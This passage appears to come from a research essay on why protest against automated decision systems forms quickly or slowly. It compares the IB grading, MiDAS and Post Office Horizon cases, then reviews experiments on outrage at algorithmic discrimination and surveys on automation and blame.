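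IB examiners marked all the coursework by hand, but a fixed procedure then turned those marks and the other data into grades, which makes it an algorithm in the sense used here. The IB insisted that it was "not a computer-based algorithm". Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* notes that experts disagreed and that the IB declined to publish the model.

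Students found a common target almost at once. One of them started a petition on results day, and it had 15,000 signatures within four days, according to *Covid-19 and the International Baccalaureate* by CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University. Gulf News' *IB to make adjustments to results awarded for May 2020* (2020) later put the total at more than 24,000. The petition's hashtag, #ibscandal, named the organisation rather than the model, though many people did complain about "the algorithm".

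It was much harder for these students to organise a mass protest. Times Higher Education's *Controversy erupts over final International Baccalaureate results* (2020) reports that about 89,000 of them were in the United States. That leaves an average of about 565 in each of the other countries, and the average school had only 58. No education secretary could change the grades, and the IB was not accountable to voters. Some of the pressure therefore came through regulators. Norway's data protection authority treated the grades as personal data, and on 8 August it issued a draft decision ordering the IB to award them again, according to O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*.

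On 14 July the IB also opened a free review service, through which a school could submit evidence that a student, a subject or a whole year group had received the wrong results. About 700 of the 3,020 schools had used it by the deadline a month later. The dispute seems to have stayed mostly online and in schools' correspondence. The review service, which English students lacked, may have helped to keep it there, but the fact that IB students were scattered would explain this just as well.

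On 17 August, 43 days after the results, the IB raised some of the grades. The International Baccalaureate's *IB update on May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme results* (2020) says that students would get their coursework grade if their teachers had predicted that grade, a higher one or the one just below it, and that nobody's grade would fall. A student with a predicted 6, a coursework grade of 5 and a final grade of 4 moved up to 5. But a student with a predicted 4 and a coursework grade of 6 got no increase. In *IB offers new grades to tackle ‘algorithm’ controversy* (2020), the deputy head of an English private school complained to Tes about this anomaly and expected more appeals.

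Unlike England, the IB refused to award the teachers' grades. International Baccalaureate's *May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme Results Adjustment FAQ* (2020) explains that teachers had predicted 35.4% more 7s, the top grade, than before, and that the IB had real coursework to rely on instead. This position was reasonable, but it meant the concession satisfied fewer people.

England's government reversed course on the same day. The IB can't have been copying it, because the IB had arranged for schools to see the revised grades from 5 a.m. GMT and says it had spent many days preparing them. Scotland had given way the week before and may have influenced the IB. The two groups of students did not merge into one movement. Tes' *IB students across the world hurt by UK A-level mess* (2020) complained on 21 August that the British government seemed to have forgotten the IB students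 when it helped everyone else.

The two exam cases suggest that being scattered did little to stop students from agreeing on a target, but made it harder for them to force a quick and complete reversal. Part of the difference may be that the IB students were the first that summer to object to calculated grades, so they had no earlier victory to cite.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases. For 22 months the software automatically accused people of fraud and added large penalties. The agency then seized people's wages, tax refunds and other assets. The state later admitted that it had failed to have a human check the results, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

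MiDAS flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the state's initial review found 93% of them wrong, but InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* describes 93% as the error rate for findings that no human had reviewed. The rate for all cases may have been somewhat lower, since Michigan Public (2022) put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

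Like Robodebt, MiDAS accused people one at a time and left them to disprove the accusation. But people challenged it mainly in court, and any public campaign like #NotMyDebt left little trace.

One likely reason is that MiDAS's victims had little chance of meeting. They were about one in 250 Michigan residents, whereas Robodebt's unlawful debts affected about one in 60 Australians. MiDAS also searched six years back, to claims made as early as 2007. Someone accused in 2014 over a 2008 claim had probably found work long before and had no reason to know anyone else in the same position. In a 2017 lawsuit settlement, the state agreed to safeguards to ensure that people would hear of an accusation and have time to respond, which suggests that many had not.

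MiDAS had a short, official and rather memorable name, yet protest against it was still slow or scattered, which suggests that a name does only so much to help protest form. A name helps people who are already looking for one another, but someone who thinks the agency has made a mistake in one file has no reason to look for others.

The United Auto Workers, a trade union, supplied some of the organisation that individuals lacked. Along with a legal centre and several of the accused, it backed the lawsuit that the state settled in 2017. A class action that began in 2015 took much longer. State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) describes two rulings by the state's supreme court. In April 2019 the court ruled that at least some of the claimants had sued in time, and in 2022 it ruled that they could seek damages. The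 state then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), more than ten years after MiDAS made its first automatic accusation.

Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 3,000 people shared the Michigan settlement. That averages less than $6,700 each before legal fees. More than nine in ten of those wrongly accused got no share of it, though the state had separately paid back money it had taken.

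Party politics may also have made a difference. In Australia, Labor could attack a scheme its opponents had built. In Michigan, a Republican attorney general first defended the agency against the class action. His Democratic successor, Dana Nessel, had called its conduct "egregious" while campaigning in 2018, but once in office she appealed against the claimants too. Neither party then had much to gain by keeping MiDAS in the news.

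### The Post Office's Horizon software

Horizon is the accounting software that the UK Post Office began installing in its branches in September 1999. Most branches belong to self-employed postmasters, whom the Post Office held responsible for any money missing from their accounts. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes made Horizon show losses that had never happened, and that some employees of its supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the roll-out that this could happen. The Post Office nevertheless demanded the money, and in England and Wales it brought its own prosecutions until 2013.

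The inquiry estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon data. Thousands more repaid losses that did not exist. Horizon produced figures that managers, investigators and courts treated as proof, whereas the other systems discussed here judged people directly. This makes Horizon a less exact comparison than MiDAS, but it is the best evidence of how long an organisation can keep the victims of one system isolated from each other.

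Postmasters started complaining almost as soon as Horizon arrived. The Independent's *The key events leading up to Post Office inquiry report publication* records that one of them, Alan Bates, reported problems in 2000. The postmasters used the system every day and knew its name and who owned it, but most didn't know that anyone else had the same trouble.

Many postmasters thought they were alone, partly because the Post Office told them so. In *Mr Bates vs The Post Office depicts one of the UK's worst miscarriages of justice*, Augustine, Lodge and Radic (2024) used hundreds of inquiry transcripts and their own interviews to examine why so few victims spoke out. Postmasters repeatedly recalled staff telling them they were the "only one". Katherine McAlerney believed this for about four years, until she came across an article about Horizon. Noel Thomas went to prison in 2006 and did not meet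 another victim for nearly three years.

The lie worked because only the Post Office could see every complaint. Jacqueline McDonald's branch in Oxfordshire called the helpline 256 times in the period before the audit that led to her suspension. Callers like her could not find out how many other branches were calling. People who received Robodebt letters could not see who else had received one either. They could at least infer that there were others, because the government published its targets and ministers boasted of the savings.

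Augustine and colleagues found other reasons for silence:

- Neighbours shunned people accused of theft, and local newspapers described them as stealing from pensioners. One man hid his conviction from close relatives for 20 years.
- Investigators seized records and locked postmasters out of Horizon, which left them with nothing to show a journalist or a lawyer.
- The Post Office had an excellent reputation, and many people assumed that a computer was more likely to be right than a shopkeeper.

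The criminal courts made this worse. Lawyers commonly advised defendants to plead guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison, and it is hard to start a campaign after pleading guilty. The postmasters' national federation did not reliably help. One couple told the inquiry that it had referred them to a solicitor who advised that one of them should plead guilty and expect "a slap on the wrist". The husband did so, and the judge sentenced him to nine months in prison.

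The postmasters' isolation began to break down in 2009, almost ten years after the roll-out, when the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven victims and Bates and others formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. In Granovetter's terms, Bates had a threshold of zero but spent years without finding the person with a threshold of one. Accusations averaged about one a week, according to Augustine and colleagues, and were scattered across the country.

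Finding one another did not help every postmaster. Martin Griffiths, a postmaster in Cheshire, faced claims that may have reached £102,000. His sister told him about the alliance and others with unexplained losses, but by then he was too depressed to respond. He took his own life in 2013.

By 2016 the alliance had around 555 people ready to sue, and in 2019 a High Court judge accepted their main arguments. The Court of Appeal began clearing large groups of postmasters in April 2021. Yet most of the public showed little interest until ITV broadcast a four-part drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, in January 2024. Euronews (2024) reports that it averaged 9.8 million viewers an episode, and that more than a million people then signed a petition to strip the Post Office's former chief executive, Paula Vennells, of an honour. Computer Weekly had published nearly 400 articles on the scandal in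 the 15 years before the outcry, according to its *Post Office scandal*.

The comparison is useful because the software's name, its owner and most of the facts were as available in 2023 as in 2024. The drama had an effect that 400 articles had not. It told the story to millions of people at once, and, as Chwe observed of television, each viewer knew that many others were watching. It also gave the public individuals to sympathise with and to blame, as Gamson would have recommended. The drama wasn't solely responsible, since it followed the court victories and two years of testimony at the inquiry, and would have been riskier to make without them.

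Little of the anger that followed was aimed at software. The petition was about an executive, and Augustine and colleagues conclude that the scandal was a failure of management, not technology. Every Post Office branch was still using a version of Horizon when the inquiry published its first volume in July 2025.

### Redress for the postmasters in 2026

By 30 September 2026, the Horizon schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people and settled 87% of the claims received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That October the government set a deadline of 31 July 2027 for people with convictions to apply. It also promised independent reviews for postmasters who think they accepted too little, and an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

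The 555 people who took the Post Office to court were among those who did most to expose the scandal. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) shows that 63 of them had still not settled their claims. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, calls the compensation process slow and adversarial and puts much of the blame on the Post Office.

Nobody at the Post Office or Fujitsu has gone on trial over the scandal. Police are focusing on 15 suspects and have questioned 12 of them under caution, Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, but they don't expect to have files ready for prosecutors before late 2027. The inquiry has not yet published its final report. Even so, the campaign is moving much faster than it once did, a change that Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, dates to the drama.

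### Seven cases side by side

The table compares these systems with the four famous episodes. Times are measured from when the harm began. A "shared target" means many of the people affected were publicly blaming the same thing, whether or not they called it an algorithm.

| Case | Harm | Victims aware of the system | System named | Obvious owner | Easy fallback | Time to a shared target | Time to reversal |
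|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades | Simultaneous | Yes | Yes, "the algorithm" | Ofqual and ministers | Yes, teachers' grades | Immediate | 4 days |
| International Baccalaureate | Simultaneous | Yes | Partly; the hashtag named the IB | The IB | Partly, coursework grades | Within 4 days | 43 days, in part |
| Robodebt | Staggered | Not at first | Yes, by campaigners | The government | Staff checks, at a cost | About 4 months | 3 years 2 months |
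| Dutch childcare benefits | Staggered | Few if any | No | The tax authority | Yes, other ways to pick files | About 5 years nationally | 7 years 3 months, for the model |
| Gig work | Mixed | Yes | Usually only the company | The company | No | Often days after a pay cut | None; some concessions |
| MiDAS | Staggered | Unclear | Yes, officially | A state agency | Staff checks, at a cost | Up to about 2 years, in court | 22 months, for automatic findings |
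| Horizon | Staggered | Yes | Yes, officially | The Post Office | No | About 10 years; 24 for the public | 14 years to the end of Post Office prosecutions |

Quick protest is most clearly associated with harm that affects many people at once. In both exam cases, people had a common target within days, while in cases where the harm was staggered, this took between four months and ten years. Gig work fits this pattern, since couriers have tended to strike after sudden pay cuts that affected everyone at the same time.

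Horizon and MiDAS had official names from the start, but protest against them was still slow. Knowing about the system wasn't enough to bring quick protest either, since postmasters used Horizon every day. Every system in the table had an owner people could identify, so the table can't show whether having one affects how quickly protest forms.

An easy fallback seems to speed up an organisation's retreat more than it speeds up protest, as Pi and colleagues found. But a fallback makes little difference unless people know about the system. The Dutch tax authority could easily have replaced its model, but it had no reason to while hardly anybody knew the model existed.

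Quick protest doesn't always bring a quick reversal. Australians had a common target for their protest within months but waited three years for a reversal. Michigan stopped its automatic findings after 22 months without a mass campaign. Courts, regulators and officials can end a system while most of its victims still don't know that others were affected.

### Why the table cannot prove a cause

Chance could fairly easily produce the apparent link between simultaneous harm and quick protest. Six cases remain after excluding gig work, which is really hundreds of separate disputes. If timing made no difference, the two simultaneous cases would still be the two quickest one time in 15. The exam cases aren't independent, though, because they came from the same pandemic in the same summer. Counting them as one case leaves five and raises the chance to one in five. The table also compares several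 features, which makes it more likely that at least one would line up with speed by accident.

A more serious problem for the timing explanation is that people affected all at once also faced a different kind of harm from those affected at different times. Students received a disappointing grade, while welfare recipients, Dutch parents, unemployed people in Michigan and postmasters faced a demand for money, often with an accusation of dishonesty. Shame could explain their slowness just as well as timing does. Students could also compare the official grade with a teacher's, so they knew straight away that something had gone wrong. A postmaster had to work out whether a missing £2,000 had ever existed.

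Somebody eventually exposed all seven systems, so the slow cases, like the famous ones, are selected on the outcome. If the victims of many other systems still blame themselves, even the campaign over Horizon was unusually successful. Some entries also depend on judgement. Michigan and Australia could both have gone back to checking cases by hand, but whether that counts as an easy fallback depends on how much weight one gives to the lost savings.

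Separating the effect of timing from that of shame would require a case in which an authority accused many people at once. The Dutch scandal includes a small example. Families who used an Eindhoven childminding agency lost their payments together and found out about one another well before most other affected parents did. Their case suggests that being affected at the same time and having a common meeting point help even when people are accused of fraud. But the families still waited three years for a favourable report from the Ombudsman, while students with bad grades got them changed in a weekend.

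## Experiments on anger at algorithms

We can't tell from the exam protests whether students would have been as angry at a person who marked them down. Experiments come closer to answering that question. A researcher describes the same wrong to hundreds of people, tells a random half that an algorithm did it and the rest that a person did, and compares how angry they are.

Most experiments of this kind have found somewhat less anger at the algorithm than at a person. This outrage deficit should make it harder to mobilise people against software than against an official, which seems discouraging for anyone who hopes that automated control will give protesters a target. How much harder depends on the size of the deficit and on whether it extends to the organisation that chose the software.

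### Sexism by software and by a person

For *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies on sexism in hiring. In most of them, participants read about AeonTech, a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. Either a self-learning algorithm called SigmaEvalu8 or a human resources specialist rated each application from one to five stars, and systematically gave women fewer. The story drew on a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then scrapped, which had marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

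The table gives the main result of each study. Scores run from 0 to 100, except in studies 5 and 6, which used a scale from 1 to 7.

| Study | People analysed | What they rated | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 in the United States | Prejudice behind the ratings | 54.04 | 72.43 |
| 2 | 770 in the United States | Outrage at the discrimination | 61.10 | 73.40 |
| 3 | 458 in the United States | Outrage at the company after the discrimination | 64.50 | 60.15 |
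| 4 | 211 in the United States | Negative view of the company | 54.44 | 59.74 |
| 5 | 155 technology workers in Norway | Outrage at the discrimination | 6.16 | 6.60 |
| 6 | 783 in the United States and Canada | Outrage at the discrimination | 5.52 | 5.85 |
| 7 | 737 in the United States | Outrage at the discrimination | 51.83 (humanlike), 52.12 (tool-like) | Not tested |
| 8 | 225 men in the United States and Canada | Company's legal liability | 49.08 | 66.58 |

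The 12-point gap in study 2 is fairly small relative to how much people's answers varied. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about the specialist would be angrier than a randomly chosen person who read about the algorithm about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Bigman and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, and the figure was only about 57%. They also found a gap when the discrimination concerned race or age, and in one small study of racial discrimination the figure was about 71%.

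The Norwegian participants worked for five companies that supply technology to banks, and they imagined the discrimination happening at their own employer. Their average rating of 6.16 for the algorithm was still close to the top of the scale. The gap was larger among those who said they knew more about AI and absent among those who said they knew least, so ignorance of how algorithms work does not seem to explain it.

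The Norwegians also said what the company should do next. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether it should apologise, investigate itself and try to hire more women, or on whether it should get rid of the culprit. A sample of 155 could easily miss a modest difference. Still, if people make the same demands whether they score 6.2 or 6.6 for outrage, the deficit in outrage may matter little for what protesters ask for.

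In studies 2 and 6, the initial sample showed no statistically significant gap in outrage. The researchers then recruited more people, and the gap became significant. Adding participants after seeing the results makes false positives more likely, but the researchers disclosed it, registered the extra recruitment in advance and applied a stricter test, which the results passed. Given these safeguards and the replications, the outrage deficit is probably real, at least for stories like these.

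The size of the gap is less certain. In study 2, people said whether the algorithm "dislikes women" just before they rated their own anger, and the question may have reminded them that software has no feelings about women. In study 6, they rated their anger first, and the gap was smaller.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reported a contrary result. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people saw the same discriminatory act as more motivated by sexism when an algorithm committed it. The abstract does not describe the scenarios, so it is hard to tell why the result differed. One possibility is that people increasingly expect algorithms to be biased. Whatever the reason, the belief that machines have no prejudices does not seem to be fixed.

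### Programmers and employers

According to Bigman and colleagues, people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates because they attribute less malice to software than to a person. Discrimination angers people partly because they think the culprit has something against the victims. This fits Gamson's view that outrage needs a human culprit.

Study 6 tested the explanation by telling some participants about the company whose programmers had written the software. Outrage at the algorithm averaged 5.83, about the same as outrage at a human culprit, when the company was known for treating women badly. It fell to 4.96 when the company had been founded by women and paid everyone equally.

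That difference of 0.87 is more than twice the gap between the algorithm and the human specialist, so in this study who made the algorithm mattered more than whether an algorithm or a human was at fault. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been reacting to the programmers' employer, which underpaid its own female staff. The result supports the prediction that people will be more outraged when they can connect a system to someone they can blame. It also suggests that a reputation for fairness can protect organisations, since it made people more forgiving of an unfair result.

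Study 7 gave the explanation less support. Some participants read that the algorithm formed tastes and opinions "just like a human", while others read that it was a mathematical tool. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46.42 to 59.79, so it should have raised outrage too, but outrage stayed the same. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people also trust and forgive humanlike machines more, and that the effects cancelled out. That is possible, but they had not predicted it, and it means that perceived prejudice cannot fully explain outrage.

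Study 3 is probably the most relevant to protest, because a crowd usually directs its demands at an organisation. Participants first learned only how AeonTech screened applications, and rated their outrage at the company. Outrage was 23.58 among those who read that it used an algorithm and 11.42 among those who read that a person did the screening. They then learned that the screening had discriminated against women. Outrage rose by about 41 points in the algorithm group and about 49 in the other group.

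Bigman and colleagues emphasise that anger rose less at the company that used the algorithm. But people protest because of how angry they are, however much their anger has risen, and that company ended up slightly more unpopular, although the difference was not statistically significant. Some people had objected to handing the decision to software in the first place, which made up for the smaller rise. However, the same question may have meant different things each time. Before they knew of any discrimination, people who were angry at AeonTech's "hiring practices" could only have been angry about the screening method.

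The company did benefit in study 4, in which people compared an employer that used an algorithm with one that used a specialist. They judged the employer with the algorithm a little less harshly when women lost out, but also gave it less credit when women did well.

The largest benefit appeared in study 8, where men read that rejected applicants were suing the company. Their agreement that the company was liable was 66.58 when the culprit was a human and 49.08 when it was an algorithm. However, the lawsuit alleged intentional discrimination and all the questions were about intent, which people could be expected to see less of in a company whose software had gone wrong. American law also allows claims against employment practices with unjustified discriminatory effects, whatever the employer intended, but the questions didn't cover such claims.

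### The desire to punish

Besides feeling anger at a wrong, people may want somebody punished for it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports six experiments in China with 1,165 participants. In one, a bank offered a husband a credit limit of 50,000 yuan and his wife 30,000, although they had the same income and owned everything jointly. In the others, a company rejected job applicants because of their education, ethnicity, age or sex.

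People wanted to punish the human culprit more than the algorithmic one in every experiment, although the gap in the credit experiment (5.29 to 4.97 on a scale from 1 to 7) fell just short of statistical significance. The gap was wider for age discrimination (5.29 to 4.61).

Xu and colleagues think this is because people see algorithms as lacking free will. To test this, they told some students that a recruitment algorithm made its own choices and could have chosen differently. The students' desire to punish it was 4.56, compared with 3.94 for an ordinary algorithm and 4.98 for a human manager. In another experiment, an algorithm with the human name Qizhi introduced itself in the first person. People wanted to punish it more than an otherwise identical algorithm called R2000 (4.97 versus 4.43), but less than the manager (5.52).

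This result differs from study 7 by Bigman and colleagues, where a humanlike description did not change outrage. The studies used different measures in different countries, so the results do not necessarily conflict. If the Chinese finding holds more widely, software that calls itself "I" may attract more blame than a formula does.

Someone might not want to punish an algorithm because punishing software is pointless, and still want to fine the bank that used it. Xu and colleagues asked only about punishing the algorithm or the employee, so their results cannot show whether people would let the organisation off. Perhaps more surprisingly, the average desire to punish the algorithm was near or above the middle of the scale in all six experiments.

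### Willingness to act together

Outrage and a wish to punish don't necessarily lead people to protest. *When AI Discriminates* (Akay, 2025), a master's thesis at Sabancı University in Istanbul, measured how willing people said they were to act. Akay showed 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States an invented news report about discrimination against women by AI systems, the same discrimination by human experts or officials, or an unrelated subject. Participants then rated how likely they were to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment. The Americans also rated how likely they were to share posts about it.

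| Report | Türkiye: threat to women | Türkiye: willingness to act | United States: threat to women | United States: willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by AI | 4.52 | 5.76 | 5.01 | 5.11 |
| Discrimination by people | 5.56 | 5.74 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| Unrelated subject | 3.26 | 5.62 | 3.97 | 5.15 |

All scores are out of 7. People in both countries thought the AI systems were less of a threat to women than the human discriminators were, which resembles the outrage deficit. But their willingness to act did not differ significantly between the reports.

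Participants who read about discrimination, whether by an algorithm or a person, were no more willing to act than those who read an unrelated report. The experiment therefore cannot show that algorithms mobilise people as well as human culprits do, because human discrimination produced no rise in willingness that could have been smaller for algorithms.

Most participants, especially in Türkiye, were already quite willing to support women's equality, and one news report was unlikely to change that. In Türkiye, women scored 5.96 and men 5.14, so the participant's sex made far more difference than the report. The questions also concerned a general cause, and someone who wants a company to stop using a particular system might not become more likely to donate to a women's organisation.

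*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants of all political leanings condemned algorithms that favoured historically privileged groups in hiring or bail decisions, which suggests that people with different politics can object to the same system. The experiments did not compare algorithms with human decision-makers, so they cannot show whether people are less angry at algorithms than at humans.

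Participants disagreed, however, about a possible remedy. When the hiring algorithm instead favoured groups that had suffered past discrimination, liberals liked it as much as a neutral one, while conservatives disliked it as much as the discriminatory one. In the bail experiment, participants split by race. People might therefore unite against an algorithm but disagree about what should replace it. England's students had a remedy that was easier to agree on, which was to use their teachers' grades.

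### When the harm is closer to home

Most participants in these experiments had not been harmed themselves, and many did not belong to the group that was. This may have affected their reactions. In the large British sample, men were clearly less outraged by sexism from an algorithm than from a person. The gap was smaller among women and fell just short of statistical significance. Bigman and colleagues had not planned this comparison and treat it as a question for later research.

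In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) studied only people from the groups that the algorithms had harmed. Their experiments always involved an algorithm, so the results show what makes people angrier at an algorithm, but not whether people would have been angrier at a person.

In one experiment, 380 African Americans read about an insurer whose algorithm had made a mistake in setting car premiums. Their opinion of the company averaged 4.19 out of 7 when the mistake favoured Black customers, and 2.34 when it harmed them. The average fell further, to 1.81, when they learned that the algorithm had used information that stands in for race, as a postcode can.

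An explanation could also calm people down. In one experiment, 422 women read about a university whose software had treated female students unfairly when offering online courses. They rated the university more favorably when told that the software had relied on statistical facts about women (4.66) than when given no such explanation (4.11). Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argue that people object most when an algorithm seems to be sorting them into groups as a prejudiced person would. If they are right, "it's just statistics" may be a fairly effective excuse, even with the people who lose out. This worries them because the explanation doesn't make the discrimination any less real.

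They also analysed 2,244 complaints about financial companies that older Americans had sent to a federal regulator, all containing words such as "algorithm" or "computer". Complaints that also contained words about discrimination were more negative in tone. This is weak evidence, because the search counted any word containing "fair". It would have included complaints that merely cited the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and a word like "unfair" is negative in itself.

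Losing a job or a university place to an algorithm is also different from belonging to a group that one has harmed. *For me or against me?* reports six experiments, with 2,794 participants, on decisions that helped or hurt the participants themselves. They thought an unfavourable decision was fairer, and reacted less negatively to it, when AI had made it. They seem to have reasoned that AI has no emotions and so was unlikely to have treated them badly out of dislike.

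Welfare recipients and job applicants, not just onlookers, may therefore take bad news more calmly from a machine. But in the experiments, reminding people that AI can be biased shrank the difference in perceived fairness. So the first people to receive an automated refusal may be more likely to accept it as impartial than those who receive the same refusal after weeks of bad publicity from campaigns like #NotMyDebt.

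### Whether officials can hide behind an algorithm

Critics of automated government often fear that officials will escape blame by following a computer's advice. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* with 2,765 Americans. Participants read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The man then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge decided alone or took advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

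On a 100-point scale, people blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm's advice about nine points more than one who had decided alone, and a judge who had ignored its recommendation of prison about six points more. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects. Ozer and colleagues warn against making much of such small differences, and they found none in a later sample.

People blamed the algorithm too, but they did not blame the judge any less. Ozer and colleagues also found some evidence that people blamed the judge more if they thought that following the algorithm meant neglecting a duty to decide. Boris Johnson's "mutant algorithm" remark similarly seems not to have deflected blame from officials.

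*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) provides some evidence on the other side. It describes a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The results may differ because Ozer's judge only took advice and still made the decision. People expect a judge to consider each case, but they may expect less of a minister who approves a system that handles hundreds of thousands of cases. Robodebt and Ofqual's grading model were both closer to the minister's situation, so an experiment about a minister and a benefits system would be a better guide to them than one about a courtroom.

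### How angry crowds form despite the deficit

Many people can be angry at an algorithm even if the average anger is lower than it would be at a person. The Norwegian workers were furious at the algorithm, only a little less than they would have been at a colleague. A protest requires enough people to be angry enough, whether or not a human culprit would have made them angrier.

The experiments also kept the amount of harm the same, while real software tends to increase it. Suppose that anger follows a bell curve and that 5% of people would protest if a manager wronged them. Reducing everyone's anger by the gap in Bigman and colleagues' study 6 would leave about 2.7% willing to protest against an algorithm. But a manager who wrongs 200 people would face about 10 protesters, while software that wrongs 20,000 would face about 540. The share willing to protest might fall less in practice, because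 outrage at the algorithm varied more in that study than outrage at the person, which would leave more people very angry.

The outrage deficit could matter more where harm arrives slowly. If only ten people are angry in any month, as in the earlier example based on Granovetter's model, calming one of them may be enough to prevent a protest. The deficit may partly explain why some automated systems drew no crowd of protesters, even if it made little difference in Parliament Square.

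Participants also answered the questionnaire alone. None of the experiments let them find out how angry the others were, which Chwe would expect to matter most. Someone who scores 61 on an outrage scale might stay at home, or might join a march after seeing how many others are angry. Participants also read about only one case, whereas people who followed Robodebt read one story after another for years, and "the computer made a mistake" becomes a much less convincing excuse with repetition.

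People's view of an algorithm also depends on what they compare it with. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey about discrimination by AI systems and by human recruiters. AI looked less problematic to people who had thought about human recruiters first. For students in England, the comparison with their teachers' grades made the algorithm look worse.

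Finally, nearly all the experiments on outrage and punishment were about discrimination, where the culprit's motive matters a great deal. An algorithm may seem less sexist than a manager, but someone who receives a demand for money they do not owe can object to it without considering whether the sender is prejudiced. The deficit might be smaller for such errors, or absent.

A more realistic experiment would give people something to lose and a way to act together. Researchers could pay small groups for online work, then have either a manager or software cut their bonuses unfairly. Members could see one another's losses and give up some of their remaining pay to force a reversal. The experiment would be expensive because researchers would need about 200 groups with a manager and 200 with software, or 4,000 people in groups of ten, to have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as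 the one in study 6.

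## Surveys and protests about automation and AI at large

In every case so far, a particular system affected particular people. When automation spreads through a whole economy, there may be no such system. A bank clerk who loses her job because customers have switched to an app has no score or file to appeal against, and the bank, its competitors and the customers all contributed to the loss. Before AI chatbots became common, researchers found that workers in this position were often angry at politicians but seldom at the technology.

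### Workers at risk who opposed trade and immigration

*Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gallego and Kurer, 2022) reviewed research on how automation affects politics in rich democracies. The most consistent finding was that workers who lose out turn against the political establishment, often by voting for right-wing populists. Those parties campaigned against immigration and trade but rarely against machines, although economists generally think technology eliminated more middle-income jobs than either immigration or trade did.

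Gallego and Kurer credit the political scientist Nicole Wu with the most developed account of this misplaced blame. Wu used a 2016 national American election survey in which people described their jobs. She gave each job a published score from 0 to 1 for how likely computers were to take it over, then compared the scores with people's political views, controlling for education, income, party, nationalism, local immigration and other factors.

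People with the highest possible score had about 1.6 times the odds of holding a more restrictive view on immigration as those with the lowest, and about 1.4 times the odds of holding a more hostile view of free trade agreements. For example, if 40% of people in the safest jobs wanted less immigration, about 51% of otherwise similar people in the riskiest jobs would. This difference is noticeable, but smaller than the one associated with being two steps closer to the Republicans on the survey's party scale.

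Some of these workers might have opposed trade because imports actually threatened their jobs, so Wu repeated the analysis using only people in jobs with little foreign competition, such as teachers, firefighters and waiters. The links were about the same size. People in riskier jobs did not differ clearly from others in their support for government spending on science and technology. Only three of 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

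A single survey can't show that the risk of automation caused these views. The scores are also forecasts, so some people with high scores may not have known their jobs were at risk. Workers whose jobs were already highly automated were, if anything, more favourable to trade. Wu suggests that these workers had survived automation and perhaps benefited from it.

Gallego and Kurer offer three reasons why technology might escape blame. Immigrants and foreign competitors are easier to resent than machines, politicians gain more from attacking them, and automation usually happens too gradually for anyone to notice a particular moment of loss. The last reason resembles the prediction about simultaneity, but applies to a whole economy.

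Experiments by Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, support the first reason. Americans read about employers who cut costs by replacing local staff with technology or with other people. They were generally less hostile to the change, and less inclined to ban it, when technology replaced the staff. The difference was large for lorry drivers, smaller for nuclear technicians and absent for teachers, perhaps because people strongly disliked both ways of replacing a teacher.

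In further scenarios, people objected most to temporary foreign workers and to younger workers replacing older ones. Opening a branch abroad bothered them less, though still more than technology did. The objection to younger workers suggests that dislike of foreigners isn't the whole explanation. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people may also see technology as inevitable, or see profiting from low wages as more exploitative than profiting from a machine.

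### Evidence against misplaced blame

Baobao Zhang, then at MIT, ran three experiments to test whether people would blame trade less if they understood the effects of automation. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), raising awareness of automation neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies to prepare workers for new technology. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger risk to jobs than either.

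One possible explanation is that a short text can't undo years of political campaigning. Another is that people's views on immigration never depended much on what they thought had happened to jobs, in which case there was no mistake to correct.

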